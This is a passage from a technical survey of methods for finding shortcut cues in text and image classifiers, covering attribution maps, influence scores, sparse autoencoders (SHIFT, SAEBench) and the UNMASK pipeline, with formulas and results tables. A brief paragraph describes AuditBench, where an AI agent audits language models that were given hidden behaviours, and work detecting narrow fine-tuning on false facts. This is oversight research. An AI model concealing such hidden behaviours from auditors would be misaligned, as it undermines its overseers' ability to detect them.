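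The evidence about images without the tag is less clear than that conclusion suggests. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps from biased and normal models were weakly similar on the hand X-rays by the paper's scale, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. So the maps differed, but a user normally has no unbiased model for comparison and wouldn't know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on unknown cues and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of them.

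Adebayo and colleagues also studied 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who hadn't been warned about a possible shortcut gave the biased model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

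Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so someone has to think of the concept first. Explanation methods may work better on text, because words are easier to read off a list than blur is to see on a map. But cues such as tone may be as hard to highlight in a text as the blur was in an image.

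### Going back to the training examples

An attribution map can highlight only what is in the text or image it explains. Training-example attribution instead looks for the training examples that most influenced a prediction. One version, which Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, use, compares gradients:

$$I(z_{\text{train}},z_{\text{test}})=\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{train}})\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert\nabla L(z_{\text{train}})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\rVert}.$$

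Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the model's parameters. A score near 1 means a small training step on the first example would also reduce the loss on the second.

Finding the training examples that most influenced a prediction can reveal a cue that is missing from the test example. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square on training images of sheep. An ordinary attribution map for a misclassified image without the square could not show the problem, but the most influential training images were sheep with the square.

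The user still has to work out what the influential examples have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore highlight the words that make those examples influential. They first tested this on film reviews that mention a numerical rating. Switching the rating to the opposite extreme changed 38% of BERT's predictions, so the model was using the ratings. Integrated gradients alone put a rating among the top five words for 78% of the reviews, and the best combined methods did so for 98% to 99%.

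The combination can also help with word overlap in HANS. Every word of a HANS hypothesis is also in the premise, so highlighting words in the test pair can't reveal the pattern. In the influential training pairs, the top word appeared in both sentences in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the variant, compared with 17% for a random choice.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found cues that they had not planted or listed. In a dataset of offensive tweets, the method identified exclamation marks and the word "white", among others. Masking the exclamation mark changed 7.6% of predictions and masking "white" changed 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Shortcut mining requires both of these steps, finding cues and then testing whether the model relies on them. However, "white" may sometimes be relevant to whether a tweet is offensive.

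They then asked nine graduate students to find planted names, adjectives or pronouns from explanations of ten misclassified reviews. The students identified 3.7% of the planted cues from influential examples alone, 31.6% from integrated gradients and 47.0% from the two combined. Even with the best method, they missed more than half the cues, although they knew that the cues were particular words and could try their own inputs on the model.

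The method's main weakness is that it needs test examples in which the cue is present and misleads the model. In the rating test, for example, every review mentioned a rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building such a set the biggest challenge, and it is much harder when the cue is unknown.

Influence scores can also help reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT to tell short sentences from long ones, with a planted first word that matched the right answer 90% of the time. If the model ignores that word, training sentences of the same class should be equally influential whether or not they contain the test sentence's planted word. They added a penalty for any difference in influence. Accuracy on test data without the correlation rose from 76.0% to 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without the planted words. On a grammar task, it rose from 75.3%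 to 88.2%. But the penalty requires labels for the planted cue, at least on part of the training data.

### How closely planted shortcuts resemble unknown ones

Planted shortcuts are often unusually strong. The artificial tokens that Bastings and colleagues used never occur in real reviews and completely determine the label. The actor names are more realistic because they are rare and, in some versions, predict the label imperfectly. Even so, the main experiments used one actor per class, and each actor always appeared with the same label.

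A planted shortcut can also leave traces that a natural one might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts about baking. Comparing each model's activations before and after fine-tuning, on the first few tokens of unrelated text, revealed the subject of that material. An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. These results make success on narrowly trained models less convincing, but they apply less to the actor names, since more than 99% of the training reviews had no planted name.

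Natural shortcuts may be harder to locate inside a model, too. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied a 421-million-parameter model with a shortcut that nobody had planted. The model chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 67% of the time. Blocking attention to the names in four middle layers cut this to 16% and left accuracy with the original names at 90%.

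No single head accounted for more than 8.8 points of the effect, and the top ten heads accounted for only 29% of the combined effect of all heads. A method like HTA, which keeps only the heads with large effects, might miss much of a shortcut spread this widely. But the two models have different architectures, so the contrast with the actor names may not be due to planting alone. Khan and colleagues also knew which shortcut they were looking for, but they wrongly expected it to be in the first third of the network.

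Other tests on language models show that models don't always learn to rely on a planted correlation, and that detection methods can miss the errors it causes. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied the strength of planted correlations from 10% to 90% and found that models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level. Researchers therefore have to check that a model relies on a planted correlation before concluding that a search method failed by missing it. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), planted links between surnames and personal details led models to give false answers with high confidence, and methods that read the models' internal states failed to flag these answers.

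These tests differ from a real search mainly in what the searcher knows. Eshuijs and colleagues knew that the shortcut was a name, and the graduate students knew it was a word. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to a real search because an AI agent has to investigate 56 language models with different hidden behaviours. These behaviours are broader than shortcuts, but the results are still relevant to judging search methods. Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to help the agent, and the agent did best with tools that only query the model, not those that examine its internals. A high score for ranking a planted name above a random one is therefore weak evidence that a method would help someone find a shortcut they had never thought of. A failure is more informative, because a method that misses a strong, simple planted shortcut is unlikely to do better on a weak cue of unknown form.

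## Removing gender cues from a profession classifier with sparse autoencoders

Reading what a model represents internally helps to find shortcuts nobody has thought of. Single neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break a classifier's activations down into more readable features. They judged which of these features had nothing to do with the task, switched those off and retrained the classifier. They call the method SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

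### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $v_i$, is the direction that this feature adds to the activation. The activation is then a sum of features plus an error $\epsilon$, the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild:

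$$x=\sum_i f_i\,v_i+b_{\text{dec}}+\epsilon.$$

Training typically minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to learn.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, as it processed general text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. In the layer their classifier used, about 61 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction explained 88% of the variance in the activations.

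They also asked people to rate how interpretable the features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most to the classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the neurons that mattered most. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

### A training set that can't separate gender from profession

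The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset labeled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender matched profession in every training example. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier was a single linear layer on Pythia's activations, averaged over the biography. It got 61.9% of the professions right, and its answer matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses.

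Many earlier remedies rely on training examples that contradict the gender cue, and this training set has none. Just Train Twice would have no such examples to upweight, and group DRO would have no examples for two of the four groups.

### The four steps of SHIFT

The first step scores each feature by its causal effect on the classifier. The score is the change in the loss when the feature is set to zero:

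$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x)=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x),\qquad m(x)=-\log C(y\mid x),$$

where $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for a female nurse and falls to 0.6 when a feature is switched off. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature's score is 0.41.

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the scores with integrated gradients, using ten steps between zero and each feature's actual strength. They added up each feature's scores over the tokens of a biography, averaged these totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction. A feature for nursing and a feature for women both help to predict the training label, so the scores don't show which one to remove.

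In the second step, the researchers judged whether each of the 67 features was relevant to profession. They looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant.

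The third step sets those 55 features to zero whenever the model runs. This subtracts each removed feature's contribution, $f_i v_i$, from the activation and leaves the rest, including the error $\epsilon$, unchanged. The optional fourth step retrains the linear layer on the same male professors and female nurses. Retraining can recover accuracy lost in the third step, with the gender cue now much less available.

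### Results

The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Best neurons removed, using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best features removed, using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
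| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck classifies a biography using only its similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Someone has to list the relevant concepts, whereas SHIFT relies on a person recognising irrelevant features. For the two rows marked "using balanced labels", the researchers used gender labels from the balanced set to find the 55 neurons or features most responsible for predicting gender. Even with this advantage, removing neurons worked much less well than SHIFT.

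With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched the oracle. Retraining mattered even more on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model. Removing 43 of 46 features raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, and retraining then raised it to 92.9%. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect on either model, so the choice of features mattered.

SHIFT used labels from the balanced set only to measure the result. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues, because the person who judged gender irrelevant to the task supplied information that the training labels lacked. If the task had been to classify people by gender, that person would have removed the nursing features from the same list of 67 instead.

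Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can work without anyone knowing the unintended cue in advance. That is plausible here, since many of the 67 features responded to gendered names or pronouns, and a reader who knew nothing about the training set might well have noticed the pattern. But the researchers had built the training set around gender, so they knew what to look for. A better test would give the list of features to people who didn't know how the data had been chosen.

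### Deleting "she" works about as well

A more damaging objection is that the task is too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training on the same biased data, gives 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. This is as good as SHIFT with retraining, and it needs no autoencoder. The comparison is inexact because these figures come from an earlier layer of Pythia than the one Marks and colleagues used. On their layer, deleting the words gave 86.5% accuracy.

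The post also reports results for removing only some of the 55 features. Removing just the 10 found right after the model looks up each token gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the result for all 55. At that point the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens, so these features can hardly represent more than individual words. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% accuracy and 58.5% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was still far above the original 24.4%, so SHIFT has some effect beyond single words, but single words account for most of its effect.

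Deleting words requires already knowing that gender is the shortcut, whereas SHIFT could reveal it. But the word counts used on inference data could reveal it too, because "she" must be far more common among the female nurses than among the male professors. A count would almost certainly put "she" near the top of the list, next to "nurse". This experiment therefore gives no evidence that sparse features can find a shortcut that counting would miss. Showing that would require a cue that no short list of words captures, such as tone.

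Removing a bias is also different from removing all information about gender, which some uses need. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce its stereotypes about professions and education, and checked that it could still recognise the demographic groups associated with names. Choosing features by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming this ability. Choosing them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education, so no single method was best for every bias.

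### A benchmark for removal

SHIFT needs a person to read the features, which is too slow for comparing many autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model that judged the 50 highest-scoring features. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, which suggested that a benchmark could omit it. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a fully automatic version called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR).

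*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) sets out how the benchmark works. Each task has an intended label and a spurious one, such as profession and gender in Bias in Bios, or product category and sentiment in Amazon reviews. The test has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, on data in which the two labels go together.
2. Train a second probe to predict the spurious label.
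3. Switch off the $k$ features that contribute most to the second probe.
4. Measure the first probe's accuracy on the intended label, using balanced data.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the first probe's accuracy before the features are switched off, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy without the spurious correlation. Putting the Pythia results for SHIFT without retraining into this formula gives $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or about 0.86.

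In the second step, the benchmark selects features with a probe trained on gender labels, so someone has already identified the shortcut and labelled the data for it. Nobody has to notice gender in a list of features or decide that it is irrelevant. A high score means that an autoencoder makes a known cue easy to remove, but it gives little evidence about whether the autoencoder would help anyone find an unknown one.

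The scores are modest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a standard autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Switching off 10 features recovered 17% of the lost accuracy on average, and switching off 500 recovered 35%.

Chanin also found that SCR is a poor guide to an autoencoder's quality. When 500 features were switched off, the SCR score fell as the autoencoders were trained for longer, as if training made them worse. With 10 features switched off, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On artificial data with known true features, autoencoders that had learned those features better tended to score lower when many autoencoder features were switched off. Chanin advises against using SCR to evaluate autoencoders.

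This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which scores improved on average during training. But 85% of that improvement came in the first tenth of a run of about 200 million tokens, while Chanin's longest runs used 1.5 billion. The score may rise quickly at first and then slowly fall, though differences between the two versions of the test could also explain the conflict.

Other work in 2026 reports better SCR results from new kinds of autoencoder. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined several autoencoders and got better results than with a single one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tied the two halves of each feature more closely together. This raised the score at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it was slightly worse than ordinary training when few features were active. Chanin estimates that a difference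 between two single runs must exceed about 0.03 with 10 features switched off, or 0.09 with 500, to be distinguishable from noise. SCR measures how well a known shortcut is removed, so even a reliable gain would not show that an autoencoder is better at finding unknown ones.

### Searching without a named cue

Some uses of sparse features come closer to shortcut mining. HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues, 2025) searches a set of texts for features that predict a label and describes them in plain language. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) mention two of its findings in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Headlines or stories that mention "being surprised or shocked" got more engagement, and reviews that mention food safety problems were associated with lower restaurant ratings.

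This is like counting how often words appear with each label, but it counts concepts instead, so it can pick up a theme that people express in many different ways. Like a word count, it describes only the data. A person still has to judge the findings, since a concept such as food safety can be a good reason for a low rating.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a visual tool that starts from a trained classifier instead. Their example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active for any token. For each feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts how the model classified them. A user can then find, for example, the features associated with science articles that the model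 mistakes for business.

Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes trying the tool on the news classifier. They found the rankings helpful but couldn't interpret some of the features. For some features with high error rates, they couldn't tell from the short snippets whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong label.

The rankings are based on correlations, so a feature that correlates with errors may only indicate that an article is difficult. Ranking by errors can also miss a shortcut that works well on the available data, because it produces mostly correct answers. A better way to find such a shortcut would be to rank features by how strongly they correlate with a predicted label, then look for ones that seem irrelevant to that label. Switching off a suspicious feature would then test whether the model relies on it.

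Dugan and colleagues came closer to a complete search. They studied detectors that classify text as written by a person or a language model. On a dataset of academic peer reviews, every detector they trained was almost perfect, so the researchers suspected that the data contained shortcuts.

Their procedure has a check that SHIFT lacks. A language model writes a short description of each feature, then uses the description to predict how strongly other texts activate the feature. The researchers keep only features with sufficiently accurate predictions and train a simple classifier on them. They also fine-tuned a version of Gemma-2-2B as a detector and examined its features the same way.

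Some of the most important features responded to very specific cues that nobody had listed beforehand. One responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 GPT-4o reviews and 11 human reviews. Another responded to the word "see" when it directs the reader to another part of the review or paper. It was active in 42,744 human reviews and 755 machine-written ones.

Dugan and colleagues tested whether the detectors used the features by having a language model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. On the peer reviews, a feature's importance score was a good predictor of the effect of removing it, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.81. On a more varied collection of texts, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.62, and the rewrites were less precise. In one case, they changed the targeted feature only slightly more than other features (0.25 against 0.22 on a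 normalised scale), so some of the measured effects may come from unintended changes.

Whether the double colons are a shortcut depends on where they come from. They may reflect the prompt or model version used to produce this dataset. If so, a detector that relies on them will fail on other machine-written reviews. But if a model always formats its reviews this way, the colons are evidence that the model wrote the text. Dugan and colleagues leave the choice to whoever runs the detector. Researchers have also begun to apply sparse features to preference data.

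### Mixed, missing and unstable features

All these methods assume that a feature corresponds to one concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features mixes correlated concepts together because this reduces its reconstruction error.

A small example shows why. Suppose concept A is present in 25% of cases, and concept B is present in a fifth of those cases and never without A. Each adds a direction of length one to the activation, and the two directions are at right angles. The autoencoder has room for one feature. If it tilts that feature's direction by an angle $\theta$ from A towards B, the average squared error is

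$$E(\theta)=0.30-0.20\cos^2\theta-0.05(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2.$$

A pure feature for A has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees, where the feature contains nearly a quarter as much of B as of A. This matches what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained such an autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, the mixing was worst in autoencoders with few features, but it didn't disappear even with 65,536 features.

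In SHIFT, a feature for nursing may also contain some information about gender, since the two are correlated in ordinary text. SHIFT would then either leave part of the shortcut in place or remove information useful for the task. This problem was evidently small in the Pythia experiment, where the final classifier's answers matched gender only 52% of the time. It could be larger for concepts that are harder to separate than "nurse" and "she".

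Chanin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting concepts, on both familiar and shifted data, even when the probes had very few training examples. Dugan and colleagues summarise the evidence more mildly, saying that classifiers built on sparse features do about as well as ordinary probes but no better. Either way, someone who already knows the shortcut and has labels for it has little reason to train an autoencoder. The main reason to use sparse features is to find cues that nobody has labelled, which a probe can't do.

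A feature's meaning may also change when the data change. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a request-refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that an autoencoder trained on data where gender and profession are correlated might learn a feature that behaves differently once the correlation is gone. Marks and colleagues reduced this risk by training their autoencoders on general text instead of the biased biographies, and their repair worked on the balanced test set.

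The F1 score of Dugan and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma detector fell from 98.0 on familiar text to 75.2 on one set of unfamiliar text. A classifier that used the fine-tuned model's sparse features fell almost as far, from 96.8 to 75.4. But one that used sparse features of the original Gemma model, from autoencoders adapted to this kind of text, scored 91.0 on the familiar text and 92.2 on the unfamiliar text. Sparse features don't always do worse on unfamiliar text, but they didn't help when the detector had already learned cues that don't carry over.

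A feature may not do what its description says, even when the description seems good. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If the dataset never contains "Tom" in any other context, the description "the word Tom" will pass every check. When they tested a sample of descriptions informally, about half were almost exact, and the others tended to be too broad. Someone using SHIFT could therefore remove or keep a feature for the wrong reason.

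A search can also miss a shortcut because the autoencoder never learned a feature for it. Brzozowski and Chung note that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features, so a cue visible in one may be missing from another. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained didn't explain 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. SHIFT leaves the unexplained part of the activations in place, and a person reading the list of features can't tell what that part contains.

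## UNMASK and shortcut candidates written by a language model

Someone who searches for shortcuts with sparse autoencoders has to interpret each feature, and may get it wrong. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, has a language model write each candidate shortcut as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Anyone can read the code, run it on a whole dataset, and use it to check whether an edit has removed the cue.

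Language models had proposed shortcuts before, but in ordinary sentences. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five examples from each of two classes and asked how the classes differed. A second model then checked how often each proposed difference held across 400 random pairs. For a dataset of spam text messages, one proposed difference was that spam contained more hyperlinks. To test this, the researchers ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a classifier trained on the dataset. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but it labelled none of them as spam after the links were removed.

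The second model was the weak point because it recognised hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule would. Newer models still have this problem. On ten simple test patterns, Qwen3-32B agreed with the correct code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% on patterns that combined several conditions.

### From 625 candidates to ten

For MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 training examples, balanced across the three labels, and hid the labels. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 40 examples at a time and asked for up to five surface patterns that the task doesn't require. One of its candidates was true whenever the hypothesis had more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. The 625 candidates then went through these steps:

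1. Remove candidates with the same or nearly the same description, which left 395.
2. Run each candidate's code on the examples that inspired it. Qwen3-32B checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. This left 301.
3. Merge candidates that are worded alike and match mostly the same examples, which left 172.
4. Test each candidate for a link with each label on 70% of the examples, then repeat the test on the other 30%.
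5. Group the survivors that tend to occur together, keep the best of each group, and take the ten with the highest scores.

The score gives equal weight to the strength of the link, the share of the label's examples that match (coverage), and the share of matches that have the label (precision).

The fourth step measures the strength of a link with an odds ratio. One candidate is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. The published coverage and precision imply roughly these counts among the 1,500 held-out examples:

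| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Has a negation word | 158 | 140 |
| Has none | 342 | 860 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158 to 140 with a negation word and 342 to 860 without one, so

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{158/140}{342/860}\approx 2.8.$$

The exact published value is 2.86. The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but the results show that it is for the whole list.

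Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if negation and the label were unrelated, with the row and column totals held fixed. It works even when the counts are small. To allow for 516 tests (172 candidates times three labels), Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

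$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha.$$

Every candidate up to that rank passes. With $\alpha=0.05$, this aims to keep the expected share of false findings among passing candidates to 5%. The largest p-value to pass was 0.004, while the stricter Bonferroni correction would have required one below about 0.0001. Candidates also need an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and at least five matches.

### Testing whether the model uses the cue

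The next two steps examine the trained model. The first is a quick screen using examples that contain the cue but don't have its associated label, such as hypotheses with "not" that aren't contradictions. A candidate passes if the model predicts the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. All ten MNLI candidates passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

The main test uses counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and the code confirms that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new version without knowing what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For an original text $x$, its edited version $x'$ and the label $y_k$ associated with the cue, the probability shift is

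$$\Delta p = p(y_k\mid x')-p(y_k\mid x).$$

If BERT's probability for contradiction falls from 0.90 to 0.82, the shift is −8 points. A cue counts as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model:

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift on BERT | Confirmed on |
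|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
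| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but a negative one in only one of them | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
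| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The ten cues amount to about three shortcuts: word overlap, negation and similar absolute words, and length. The paper mislabels the fifth cue as "contradictory absolute terms". Its code returns true whenever "never" appears in one sentence and none of the four words appears in the other, so the terms don't have to contradict each other. The check in step 2 missed this mistake, but a reader can catch it by reading the code.

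### An odds ratio of ten and only 27 edits

The last cue in the table has the strongest link to its label and the highest overall score, but UNMASK didn't confirm it on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this cue is poor evidence for it. The cue matched only about six held-out examples, five of them contradictions, and the test on the models used 27 edited pairs. BERT's average shift on those pairs, −7.4 points, was larger than its shifts for two cues that passed, which were tested on 75 and 78 pairs. By the paper's calculation, 27 pairs gave a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

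Nearly every example that matches this cue also matches the cue above it in the table, which UNMASK confirmed on BERT. This cue is best described as "not confirmed" for BERT, because BERT may still use it.

A better example is the cue that combines "is" or a similar word in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio is 5.39. On the same 78 edited pairs, BERT's probability for contradiction fell clearly, while RoBERTa's barely changed (p = 0.91). Both models had the same training data, so no statistic of that data could have predicted the difference.

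### What an edit changes besides the cue

When several cues occur in one example, GPT-4o removes them together, and the shift counts towards each of them. In the paper's example about temples in Nepal, the hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, because no one knows the style. A single edit removed four cues. BERT may be using only the negation in "no", but the shift would still count towards the cue that also requires "is" in the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shift is an upper limit on what each cue contributes.

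An edit can also remove too little. In the new version, the temples "cannot" take the pagoda form because the style is "unknown". Neither word is on the list of 21, so the code counts the negation as removed, although the sentence is as negative as before. If BERT responds to negation in general, this edit understates how much it relies on negation.

Edits that change the correct label cause the opposite error. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that 45 kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If 10% of edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a model that used no shortcuts could show an average shift of up to −10 points, as large as many in the table. RoBERTa's results are some evidence against this explanation for the three BERT-only cues. Label-changing edits should have shifted RoBERTa's predictions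 too, but its shifts on the same edits were under 3 points.

There is no such reassurance for word overlap, where both models shifted a lot. GPT-4o often has to rewrite much of a pair to leave its two sentences with at most two words in common. Testing on equally heavy rewrites that keep the overlap would show how much of the 15-point shift comes from the rewriting itself.

### Why sentiment words failed the test

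All ten finalists for each film-review dataset, SST-2 and IMDB, were based on sentiment words such as "worst" and "excellent". Their average odds ratio was about 5, higher than for most of the MNLI cues. UNMASK confirmed none of the five SST-2 cues and eight IMDB cues that had enough examples to test. The average shifts were −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 points on IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this. Sentiment words express the opinion that the model is supposed to classify, so they aren't shortcuts, and the test correctly rejected them all. The result shows that the test can reject cues with strong correlations, and that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words when the rest of the review conveys the same opinion. If a review calls a film terrible and pointless, deleting "terrible" leaves "pointless", which still supports the answer "negative".

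The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts in how BERT classifies film reviews. It didn't test names like Spielberg, because none were among the finalists, and its results come from one training run of one model. The appendix's claim that models have learned to ignore these words is also too strong, since a model can use a word without needing it.

The test also does not reliably separate legitimate cues from shortcuts. In the CivilComments data on toxic comments, one cue is a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is evidence of toxicity, just as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review. Yet UNMASK confirmed this cue on both models, with the largest shift, −67 points, on BERT. BERT may depend too much on crude insults and miss politer ones, but the test can't establish that because it measures only whether a model needs a cue.

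### Deep Feature Reweighting

The confirmed cues can then define the groups for a remedy. Ravuru and Srivastava mainly use Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). DFR is based on the observation that a model that relies on a shortcut has often learned the legitimate cues too, but gives them too little weight in its last layer.

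Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with the waterbird pictures. They trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background, so the network had learned to recognise the birds.

DFR has two stages:

1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way.
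2. Freeze everything except the last layer, discard that layer, and train a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

If $z(x)$ is the frozen model's representation of a text and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the balanced dataset, the second stage finds

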